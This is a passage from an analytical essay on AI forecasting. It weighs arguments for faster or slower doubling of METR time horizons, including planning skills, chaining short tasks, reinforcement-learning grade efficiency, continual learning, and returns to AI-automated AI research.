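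Lifland thinks that going from a one-minute horizon to two minutes mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes agency. Knowledge comes in many unrelated pieces, but tasks that depend on agency draw on more similar skills, so an improvement on one should carry over to the others. He therefore expects progress to be more sudden, with later doublings requiring a smaller multiple of effective compute than earlier ones.

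Lifland doesn't expect the effect to matter much for short tasks. In *Response to titotal’s critique*, he guesses from his own coding experience that it becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. A four-month project seems to him to involve much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, a bigger difference than between a four-hour task and a one-hour task. A sceptic could take the same intuition as evidence for slower doublings, since more planning means more to learn. Lifland's conclusion follows only if planning generalises as well as he thinks.

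The group's original forecasting model gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, with each doubling 10% easier than the last. Lifland now thinks the weight should have been higher, though for the group's next model he made the effect slightly weaker, with each doubling 8% easier. He also estimated how hard doublings would be at various task lengths before checking what his estimates implied for the model. By those estimates, the model's curve speeds up too much at short task lengths relative to long ones.

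If he is right about that, most of the measurements taken so far provide little evidence about the claim, because they cover tasks that take seconds to hours. Lifland called the recent speed-up weak evidence and said that he relies more on the conceptual arguments. Jacob Hilton, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements (Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton’s Shortform*). His 5% is not directly comparable with Lifland's 45%, because Hilton was talking about fits to existing data and Lifland's confidence comes mostly from the conceptual arguments. Still, the existing data can hardly confirm or refute Lifland's claim.

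Lifland was answering a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very rapid AI progress, had suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal confirmed the arithmetic, since each gap is about six doublings and six successive cuts of 10% reduce the difficulty to 53%. But titotal doubted the premise, even for people. An amateur could get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a one-year job needs years of experience. titotal argued that the difference should be bigger for language models, because they depend on huge amounts of training data, which has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

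titotal admitted to having no experience of AI research labs, and advised the group to find an actual measure of "twice as easy". Lifland conceded that the original reasoning was underdeveloped, and the two buckets are part of his attempt to improve it. He still had no such measure, so the 8% rests on one forecaster's sense of what coding projects are like, plus a check that the resulting curve is roughly compatible with past data.

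Another LessWrong reader thought Lifland's loop of trying, failing and trying again was too general to explain much, since it also describes a bacterial colony evolving resistance to an antibiotic. In the reader's view, an engineer must have some ability that the colony lacks, such as self-representation or learning along the way. The reader asked how Lifland knew that tasks of more than 12 hours, or 48, don't require a further ability that current AI systems lack. If they do, doublings would get harder when AI reaches tasks of that length, however well it plans.

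### Work trials and jobs

Many people apply the skills argument to the task lengths AI is now approaching. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes their view that once an AI has learned the planning and error correction for multiweek tasks, it should be able to do multimonth ones too. Hiring suggests something similar about people, since employers use week-long trials to fill jobs that last for years, and people who do well in the trial usually do well in the job.

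Work trials predict job performance much less well for AI systems than for people. By 2025, AI systems could already pass plenty of work trials, but they couldn't do nearly as many of the jobs. Likewise, scores on short IQ tests help predict a person's career prospects but are almost no help in predicting how useful an AI system will be.

Measurements outside software also suggest that something other than planning often limits AI. METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models are bad at perceiving what is on the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. If general planning ability were the limit, horizons should be similar across these kinds of work. METR also mentions an OpenAI result on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs. A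 job's price should be a decent guide to the hours it takes, but price didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded.

Lifland can answer some of this. His claim is about tasks long enough for planning to dominate, and a robot that can't find the coffee filter can't yet do tasks that long. A domain where horizons are 50 times shorter might still follow the same curve a few years later. But that can't explain SWE-Lancer, because its tasks are software work. Their length apparently made no difference, and a METR staff member didn't know why.

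A commenter on Todd's post argued that the inference fails even for people. A junior developer may be good at multiweek tasks, such as adding a major feature with minimal supervision, without being roughly as good as a senior developer at guiding a project of a million lines of code.

This and the evidence from hiring can both be true. A trial for a junior post predicts how someone will do in a junior post, and a lot of that job consists of further tasks about as long as the trial, so three years in the job isn't the same as a three-year task. The success of work trials is therefore weaker evidence about very long tasks than it seems.

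### Chaining short tasks

AI may be able to do long projects as a series of short tasks, without any new skills. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that once AI reaches some horizon, an "orchestrator" should be able to split a project of any length into pieces that AI can handle. The commenter tentatively guessed that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks. The horizon would then shoot straight up for well-specified tasks that don't need heavy computing.

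An AI's ability to complete a long project as a series of shorter tasks depends on how well it checks its work. Suppose a year's project consists of 50 week-long pieces, and the AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. Without checking, the chance that all 50 succeed is about one in a quadrillion. If the AI notices every failure and tries again, with an independent 50% chance each time, it will finish the project after about 100 attempts on average.

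The problem is failures that the AI doesn't notice. To have an even chance of completing a year-long project, it can miss a failure in at most 1.4% of the pieces. For a ten-year project of 500 pieces, the limit is 0.14%. Chaining pieces together can multiply the horizon many times, but the horizon becomes infinite only if the AI misses nothing. The calculation is the same as for error recovery in the compute argument, with weeks in place of steps. It assumes that somebody has split the project well and that the pieces fit together afterwards, which may be the hardest part of a long project.

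Much also depends on what counts as a week-long task. A week of real work has vague goals, a history and colleagues who interrupt. The day-long tasks in METR's suite look more like work trials, and week-long ones probably will too. An AI that could do any real week of work might well manage a year with slight modifications. But by the time an AI can do that week of work, its measured horizon might be several months. Chaining could then still make horizons grow superexponentially, but starting from a measured horizon much longer than a week. Lifland allows for a far larger gap between measured and real horizons. His range for the measured horizon that a superhuman coder would need stretched to 1,200 years, because he wasn't sure how well METR's tasks represent real ones.

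A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that METR's measurements might miss the benefits of chaining, because METR runs models inside fairly basic software. Purpose-built software could split a large problem, check each part and save progress, and an AI might be able to build that software even if its horizon is much shorter than the project requires. The reader wasn't sure this would work, since a limited AI might just move the difficulty elsewhere. One of the forecasters replied that METR had since tried other set-ups, including Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and had become somewhat more confident that its own software brought out what the models could do. That is mild evidence against large gains from chaining so far, at least with general-purpose tools.

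### An infinite horizon

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the argument from infinity, which Kwa and colleagues also made, as the reason for preferring a superexponential trend. The argument doesn't depend on any list of skills, and it is separate from any speed-up from AI doing research.

But "the trend must speed up" can mean two things. It can mean that something about AI development will make horizons grow faster, which would be a reason to expect AGI sooner. It can also mean only that the current trend never reaches AGI, so the trend must change if AGI is coming. This second claim gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. Someone who used to think a one-month horizon was enough, and now believes AGI requires an infinite one, should expect it later. The argument from infinity supports only the second claim unless someone adds a mechanism, and the proposed mechanism comes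 from the skills argument. After a long exchange under his comment, Kokotajlo said he had become less bullish on the conceptual argument and more interested in the intuition about skills.

A superintelligence might also have a finite horizon. A physicist raised this objection in response to the same AI Futures Project post. He pointed out that a software engineer works for about 40 years and spends perhaps a quarter of that time on software engineering, so the longest task one person could complete would take ten years. An AI that reliably did ten-year tasks would already be superhuman, and one that did 200-year tasks would be obviously so. He added that chess programs are far better than any human, yet they don't solve infinitely long puzzles.

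Ordinary exponential growth reaches such horizons fairly quickly. A 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months would pass ten work-years in about three and a half years and 1,000 work-years in under six. Anyone who thinks superintelligence needs only a horizon of that length can therefore expect superintelligence soon, even if the doubling time doesn't shorten.

The point is stronger because METR times only people's successful attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but generations of skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, so it would be odd to say that a mathematician can prove it in seven years. An AI that succeeded at half of all tasks of that kind might be better at them than any human, even with a measured horizon of only seven years.

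Lifland replies that the argument depends on what "horizon" means. He defines it by how long people take to do a task, while others think of it as the task's intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps. He also lets the AI use a comparable amount of time and a proportionate share of computing power. An AI attempting a 1,000-year task therefore gets 1,000 years, so it needn't be any cleverer than an immortal computer science graduate to succeed. With those resources, an AI that plans better than people might do relatively better as tasks get longer, or its success rate might level off above 80%. In either case, its 80% horizon is infinite. It would be finite only if the success rate eventually fell below 80% at extreme lengths, which Lifland thinks is possible but substantially less likely.

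To test his intuition, he imagined human coders sped up 100 times. Suppose a coder at normal speed has a 2% chance of completing a task in the time allowed. The sped-up coder gets 100 tries, and if the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is 87%. This helps only if the coder can tell which try worked. Independence is also doubtful, because someone who lacks the right idea will probably lack it on every try. Repeated runs of an AI model on the same task mostly end the same way, too.

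Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, that doesn't tell us when growth will become faster than exponential. Lifland expects the speedup to be noticeable well before the horizon becomes infinite, though he finds it conceivable that growth stays close to exponential until then. A commenter under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* expects roughly the latter, with exponential growth until the last few doublings. On that view, superexponential growth is real but makes almost no difference to forecasts for the next few years.

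### Capability or scale

In reply to the physicist, one of the forecasters offered a toy model in which a person and an AI both make steady progress on a task. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but it gains less from each extra hour. On short tasks it wins, and on long tasks the person overtakes it. The horizon is the point where they draw level:

horizon = AI's head start / (person's progress per hour − AI's progress per hour)

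In the table, the AI's head start is worth one hour of human work, and its progress per hour improves by the same amount at each step.

| AI's progress per hour, compared with a person's | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 60% | 2.5 hours |
| 70% | 3.3 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours |
| 90% | 10 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

The physicist objected that people and AI systems both get diminishing returns from more time and eventually hit a ceiling. Even so, if the AI's ceiling is higher than the person's, the horizon on this definition is infinite, because the person never catches up.

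The table shows how a horizon could shoot up without AI progress speeding up. The AI gains ten percentage points each time, and the horizon becomes infinite because the denominator reaches zero. Similarly, in chess, the time a grandmaster needed per move to beat the best program would have risen steadily and then become infinite soon after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. A direct measure of how well the programs played would show no jump.

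Some critics therefore argue that superexponential horizons shouldn't change anyone's forecast. A chip shortage or AI that does research would change how fast capability grows, but the skills argument and the argument from infinity are only about how capability translates into hours. Lifland replied that a very high horizon is direct evidence that a model can take over coding work, so his group uses the horizon to set the requirement for doing so.

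Whether that answer works depends on how a forecaster picks the required horizon. If it comes from the work itself, for example because a company's projects take people six months, then easier final doublings mean that AI will be able to do those projects sooner. But a forecaster who first imagines how capable the AI would have to be, and then translates that into hours, won't get an earlier date from a steeper curve, because the required horizon rises along with the forecast horizon. Lifland expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, apart from any speed-up through research feedback. So he doesn't expect capability in general to accelerate for the reasons that make him expect horizons to.

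### How long AI research tasks are

Work inside AI companies may split into short tasks more easily than most work. The field moves so fast that few projects can last much longer than a year, and most probably take less than half a year. This is an outsider's guess. If it's right, horizons might grow superexponentially in AI research even if they don't elsewhere, and faster progress there would do the most to speed up everything else.

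However, the dispute also matters less if projects are short. Half a work-year is about 1,000 hours, which is only six doublings from a 16-hour horizon. If each doubling takes four months, AI reaches 1,000 hours in 24 months. If the first takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches it in about 19. A company that needs nothing longer than six-month projects would therefore get the AI it needs only about five months sooner, because most of the acceleration in Kokotajlo's argument comes at longer horizons than the company would ever use.

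Those dates depend on the assumption that six months on METR's scale means six months of real research. But METR times people who are new to the work. If newcomers are as slow at research as METR's contractors were at fixing its code, a project that takes an experienced team half a year could take them two and a half to nine years. That would add two to four doublings, and Lifland expects the effect to be strongest in the later doublings.

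## The case for slower doublings: long-task skills are harder to train

Even if Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that few skills separate month-long tasks from year-long ones, doublings could still slow down if those are the skills that current training teaches worst. Steve Newman raised this problem in August 2025 in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, on his blog Second Thoughts. AI companies let a model attempt practice tasks and adjust it after each success or failure, so it learns roughly one bit per attempt. That works for tasks that take a few seconds or minutes, but for month-long projects, Newman wrote, "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress".

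Newman also doubts that longer projects require so few new skills. With two months available, he might spend the first two weeks prototyping several approaches or taking a course in an unfamiliar technique, which might make no sense if he had only one month. Still, he says he doesn't expect successive doublings to get harder, but sees no reason for them to get easier. Most others who worry about training AI for long tasks make claims about when it will do whole jobs, so readers have to infer what their arguments imply for doubling times.

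### What a grade costs

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in low-scoring ones.

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a company can generate D tokens of attempts, and each attempt is L tokens long and gets one grade at the end, the company gets D/L grades. Doubling the length of each attempt halves the number of grades.

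In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord compares how much information models get from reinforcement learning and from pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most 16 bits of information, and for most of training about 3 bits, because the model can already guess a lot from the context. A pass/fail grade conveys at most one bit for a whole attempt. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition maths problem, so it learned less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take people an hour and a half, then the edge of what OpenAI's o3 could do, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens of output. At that length, he estimates that pre-training provides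 roughly a million times as much information per unit of compute.

The table extends Ord's guess to longer tasks, on the assumption that tokens grow in proportion to human time.

| Task length in human time | Tokens per attempt | Grades per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 1 million | 1,000,000 |
| One day (8 hours) | 5 million | 190,000 |
| One month (167 hours) | 110 million | 9,000 |
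| One year (2,000 hours) | 1.3 billion | 750 |

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel says a common training method has the model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task (*The data black hole at the center of AI*, June 2026). At 1,000 attempts per task, ten trillion tokens would cover seven or eight year-long projects. Newer models may need fewer tokens than o3 did, but they would have to need enormously fewer for ten trillion to cover many such projects.

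One bit per attempt is also a ceiling. If a model passes with probability p, the grade conveys on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

a formula that Patel uses to show how little a model learns from tasks it nearly always fails. The grade is worth a full bit at a 50% pass rate, about half a bit at 10%, and less than a tenth of a bit at 1%. Averages can mislead here. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports METR's rule of thumb for tasks at a model's 50% horizon: the model always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Pass/fail grades teach it something only on the middle third.

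### Does a rising price mean slower doublings?

The extra compute needed to train on longer tasks does not by itself slow the doublings. If a model needs the same number of graded attempts to master each new length, every doubling takes twice as much training compute as the last. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year can then complete two doublings a year for as long as that growth continues, so each doubling takes six months and task length grows exponentially.

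Longer attempts may require more grades as well. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* summarises the experience of General Reasoning, a company that works on this kind of training. It reports that the training signal gets noisier as attempts get longer. If the signal's variance doubles whenever length doubles, a company needs twice as many attempts to get an equally clear signal, and each attempt uses twice as much compute. Each doubling then takes four times the compute, or a year at the same rate of growth, but the doubling time is still constant. Doublings keep getting slower only if each one needs a larger multiple of compute than the last, or if compute growth slows.

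A one-off slowdown can happen more easily. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold a year. With compute growing fourfold, a company that trains on tasks as long as its model's horizon gets half as many grades each year as the year before. Companies could escape this for a while because they initially spent very little on reinforcement learning. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more compute when running a model takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, and that increases of this size will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate is thin and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast.

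The obvious remedy is to grade each attempt more than once. If a grader could score every ten hours of progress, the number of grades per token would stop falling as tasks got longer. One method is to train a second model to estimate partway through whether an attempt will succeed. Another is to reward sound early reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. Both have been hard to get working for language models, and Patel points to the DeepSeek-R1 paper for the reasons. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), from General Reasoning, still includes "critics", models that judge an attempt in progress, in its account of training for long tasks.

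Checkpoints can also penalize useful work on long projects. Newman will throw away most of the code from his two weeks of prototyping. A grader who rewards finished features would give those weeks a low score, even though they may be the reason the project succeeds.

Newman's phrase overstates the wait in calendar time. AI systems usually work much faster than people, so a month-long task at ten times human speed takes about 17 hours, and a company can run thousands of attempts in parallel. Speed and parallel attempts don't reduce the number of tokens, though, and they help much less when a project has to wait for customers, colleagues or a physical experiment.

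### Few bits, well aimed

It's odd that reinforcement learning works so well if grades carry so little information. Beren (2026) says in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that this puzzled him for a long time. A few hundred to a few thousand training steps often take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly, and sometimes ten steps produce a strong gain.

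His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that a pass/fail grade contains only information about completing the task, while pre-training gives a model information about every token, most of it irrelevant to the task. As evidence, he compares reinforcement learning with training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token. This supplies far more information than the grades do, so it should easily beat reinforcement learning if the amount of information were what mattered, but in practice it does worse.

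Beren still accepts much of Ord's argument. Reinforcement learning can change a model only slightly, so it can't teach anything that takes many bits of information to learn, such as a language from scratch. The model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reinforce, so developers first put it through "mid-training" on data that resembles the behaviour they want.

The dispute then depends on how much more a model that can do a week's work must learn to do a month's. If it needs only a few more bits of information, a few thousand grades may be plenty, and the price in the table hardly matters. Lifland's view of planning as a general skill suggests that the model has little left to learn. Newman's example suggests that it has more, because short tasks don't train a model to decide when to spend two weeks on prototypes.

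Ord thinks the difficulty of training long-task skills will limit the breadth of AI's abilities, but he doesn't conclude that progress on trained tasks must slow. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. By analogy, horizons for software work, which AI companies train for most heavily, could keep doubling on schedule while horizons for other work fall behind. Ord's argument is therefore better evidence that METR's trend won't carry over to other work than that the trend itself will slow.

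### Missing records

Mid-training needs examples, and long projects leave few complete ones. A software repository preserves the code people kept, but it mostly lacks the abandoned prototypes, the conversations that changed the plan, and the reasons somebody distrusted a test result. Patel argues more generally that even where the training text contains instructions for a task, it lacks the train of thought that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes.

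Outside software, there are even fewer records. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that for most work, the available text describes the work or gives advice about it but doesn't record the steps. Code is the big exception, because the text is the work itself. For example, Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion without being very good at playing it.

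Companies pay people to produce the missing examples. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample solutions, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. This gets expensive quickly as tasks get longer. In a working year of 250 days, 300 experts could write 75,000 day-long examples, or 300 year-long ones.

People learn from far less data than AI models do. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Making models bigger won't close the gap. Using the constants from the Chinchilla study, he calculates that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed to reach a given prediction error by only about a factor of ten.

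But he also explains why this may not matter much for common tasks. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so it can afford very inefficient training. The argument for slower doublings therefore depends on long projects being less alike than short tasks. That seems plausible to me, since two company launches probably have less in common than two bug fixes, but nobody has measured it.

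### Work that is hard to score

Willison (2025) quotes a test from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, for whether AI can practise something. The practice environment must be resettable, so that each attempt can start afresh, and efficient, so that the model can make many attempts. There must also be a way to reward the result. A maths problem meets all three conditions, but a six-month project to win customers for a new product meets none of them well, because the customers remember the last attempt, each attempt is slow, and sales depend on a lot besides the quality of the work.

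Even in software, automatic graders miss flaws that matter more as a project goes on. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain the code would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming issues. Newman notes that such graders can overlook code that is needlessly long, repeats something elsewhere in the project or adds unnecessary complications. These flaws do almost no harm on a two-hour task, but a team on a two-year project has to build on top of them.

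The measurements also rely on tasks that can be graded automatically. METR acknowledges that any such task could also be used to train models, so its tasks tend to resemble the ones models are trained on. Horizons on those tasks could keep doubling even if models made little progress on work that can't be graded automatically.

### Colleagues and learning on the job

Most projects that take people months involve other people, whereas every task in METR's suite is self-contained. METR points out that a three-year horizon could therefore mean either that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or that it can do the whole job alone. Results from the suite can't show which is true, because none of its tasks require the model to interact with a person.

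People also get better at a job while doing it, whereas Newman says current models do everything in their first hour on the job. When he finishes one part of a large software project, he understands the problem slightly better and may have found a useful way to test it. After twenty such small lessons, he may rethink the whole approach. If a separate AI agent does each part and then loses its memory, the lessons don't accumulate.

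The most specific mechanism for slower doublings is that people speed up as they learn a project, while an AI might not. Suppose a person spends the first month of a year-long project working at a newcomer's speed, then works five times as fast for the other eleven. (METR's contractors took at least five times as long as the maintainers on the same code.) A newcomer who never sped up would need 1 + 11 × 5 = 56 months to do the same work. For an AI that stays a newcomer, going from a one-month project to this one is nearly six doublings of work, but only about three and a half doublings in human time.

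Patel (2025) gave the lack of such learning, usually called continual learning, as his main reason for doubting that AGI was close. He doesn't think written notes can replace it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagined a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, fails, and writes down what went wrong for the next beginner.

Others think notes and better software will solve much of the problem. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi responds to Patel's complaints about his AI editing tools by arguing that far more work could go into the tools. Chiang reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers learning from material in the model's current session more data-efficient than reinforcement learning and expects it to keep improving. The saxophone may be an unfair example, since playing it is a physical skill that people can't write down. A note explaining why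 the team dropped a database design is much more useful to the next reader than a note on how to play the saxophone.

Newman doubted that models really learn new ideas within a session, because they struggled with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a couple of examples. The ARC Prize Foundation has since reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 97.5% on the original version. Developers may have trained for such puzzles, so the score doesn't prove Newman wrong, but the earlier failures no longer support his doubt.

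Karpathy's change of tone is harder for this side to explain. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was still a decade away, and a summary of the interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast lists continual learning among the missing pieces. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning between the two remarks. His best explanation is that more data, compute and reinforcement learning had made each step more reliable. Karpathy's later remark was about programming, so it isn't a retraction of his date for AGI. But it suggests that agents could handle projects of 10 or 20 hours without learning on the job. Projects lasting months may be different, since agents would have much more to remember.

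### From short tasks to long ones

If practice on day-long tasks also makes a model better at month-long ones, a company can avoid most of these costs by training on the shorter tasks, which are cheaper to grade.

There are hints of this. Newman described models in mid-2025 as mostly working on tasks of seconds to minutes, when the best horizon on METR's tasks was about two hours. If training tasks were that short, models could already do tasks much longer than those they had trained on. But AI companies don't publish the lengths of their training tasks, so Newman's description may just reflect how people were using the models. Sinha and colleagues' adding task gives a clearer hint. The researchers devised the test themselves, and reinforcement learning on reasoning stopped models from compounding their errors on it. But adding numbers for 100 turns requires no planning, so the result doesn't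 show whether judgement about a long project transfers too.

Patel thinks reinforcement learning often teaches a model to match a type of problem with a familiar way of thinking, because simple habits turn up in its attempts and get rewarded, while the more general habit of stepping back to consider the best approach rarely turns up. That would explain how a model can excel at programming contests and still leave foreseeable bugs throughout a codebase. He allows that longer tasks might force models to learn the general habit, but doubts that they will be enough.

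An AI company could test this by training copies of one model on tasks of up to an hour, a day and a week, with the same number of grades for each. It could then measure the task length at which each copy succeeds half the time, and divide that by the longest task length in its training. If long tasks need few new skills, this ratio should grow with training length. For example, the copy trained on tasks of up to an hour might manage three-hour tasks, and the one trained on tasks of up to a week might manage ten-week tasks. If the skills for long tasks are harder to train, the ratio should shrink towards one.

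A second experiment would separate planning from memory. It would give the same ten-day project to an AI, to one person who works all ten days, and to ten freelancers who work one day each and leave notes for the next. If the AI does about as well as the freelancers and both do much worse than the single person, the AI's problem is mainly lost context, and better memory could remove it quite suddenly. If the freelancers do nearly as well as the single person and the AI fails anyway, the AI lacks something that notes can't supply.

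According to Second Thoughts, Kwa and colleagues found fairly similar trends on their tidier and messier tasks. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI is improving more slowly on messy work, because none of those tasks was very messy. The slower-doublings view predicts that horizons will double more slowly on projects with colleagues, vague goals and months of history than on METR's tasks of the same length, and that the gap will widen as the projects get longer.

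## The case for faster doublings: AI that does AI research

Doublings could come faster if AI systems take over the search for better ways to teach the skills needed for long tasks, even if those skills are hard to train. Each doubling might require more effective compute than the last, but doubling times would still shrink if research by AI systems made effective compute grow quickly enough.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* made this case to governments in September 2026. Its many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced models. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.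 These AI researchers would help build better successors, the workforce would grow again, and years of progress might take months or less.

As evidence that automation is under way, the authors cite Anthropic's figure that AI systems did 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The authors think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, they accept that those two obstacles or a shortage of hardware could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, and the company employees signed in a personal capacity. They want governments to put auditors inside AI companies, collect figures on automation and the pace of progress, and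 develop options such as a speed limit on capability growth.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies.

### From more researchers to faster progress

A thousand times as many researchers wouldn't make progress a thousand times faster. To work out how much they would help, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Whitfill and colleagues used the same one to forecast a compute slowdown:

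dA/dt ∝ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, so if A doubles, a developer needs half the compute to reach the same capability. R is research effort. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The larger β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues define R as experimental compute. In the feedback argument, R also includes AI researchers, so a rise in A raises R.

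The returns to research are r = λ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when a company doubles all the research it has ever done.

Suppose AI does all the research, the company buys no more chips, and λ is 1. When software gets twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With r = 1.2, doubling the total research done makes software 2^1.2 ≈ 2.3 times as efficient, so the company can run 2.3 times as many researchers. The next doubling of total research requires twice as much work, which they finish in 87% of the time the previous doubling took. With r = 0.8, the company can run only 1.7 times as many researchers for twice the work, so the next doubling takes 15% longer than the previous one.

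The table shows what this does to the doubling time of efficiency, if the first doubling takes four months.

| Returns to research | Successive doubling times, in months | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.0, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5, 2.2, 2.0 | 20 months |
| 1 | 4.0 each time | 28 months |
| 0.8 | 4.0, 4.8, 5.7, 6.7, 8.0, 9.5, 11.3 | 50 months |

The effect on time horizons is larger. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute, or 2.2 doublings of efficiency. Each horizon doubling would then take about 22% less time than the last if r = 1.2, and about 46% more if r = 0.8. In Kokotajlo's argument from skills, each doubling takes only about 10% less time than the last.

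Companies keep buying chips, though, so returns below 1 can still shorten doubling times a lot. Suppose r is again 0.8 and the number of chips running AI researchers grows at a steady rate. Each gain in efficiency adds researchers, who produce a further gain 0.8 times as large, and so on. The series 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … sums to 5, so efficiency growth speeds up until it levels off at five times the rate it would have without feedback. An r of 1 is therefore the threshold above which acceleration continues without more chips or people.

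### Estimates of the returns

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume both have tripled each year, which gives r = 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of 1.07 with earlier ones. Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, Davidson and Houlden studied computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill studied both vision and language models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) looked at several fields.

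| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | not given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
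| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | not given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates of r are a little above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it, so a small error could move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. For language models, published figures for yearly efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If effort triples each year, r is about 0.4 with the lowest figure and 2.1 with the highest.

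Effort is no easier to measure, since AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than the estimates assume, efficiency gains should have sped up too. If they haven't, r is lower than estimated. All of these values of r come from periods when people did most of the research, and nobody knows whether they will hold when AI does it.

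### Experiments need chips

Researchers with an idea for a better training method have to test it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, and nearly all the rest went to experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run their experiments.

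How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. With the weights that Whitfill and colleagues used, about two thirds for researchers and one third for compute, a thousandfold increase in researchers multiplies research effort by 100. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the same increase achieves nothing without more compute. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of staff and compute to test which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

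Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have always also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If a test needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many tests. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, so a fixed number of chips needn't stop the acceleration.

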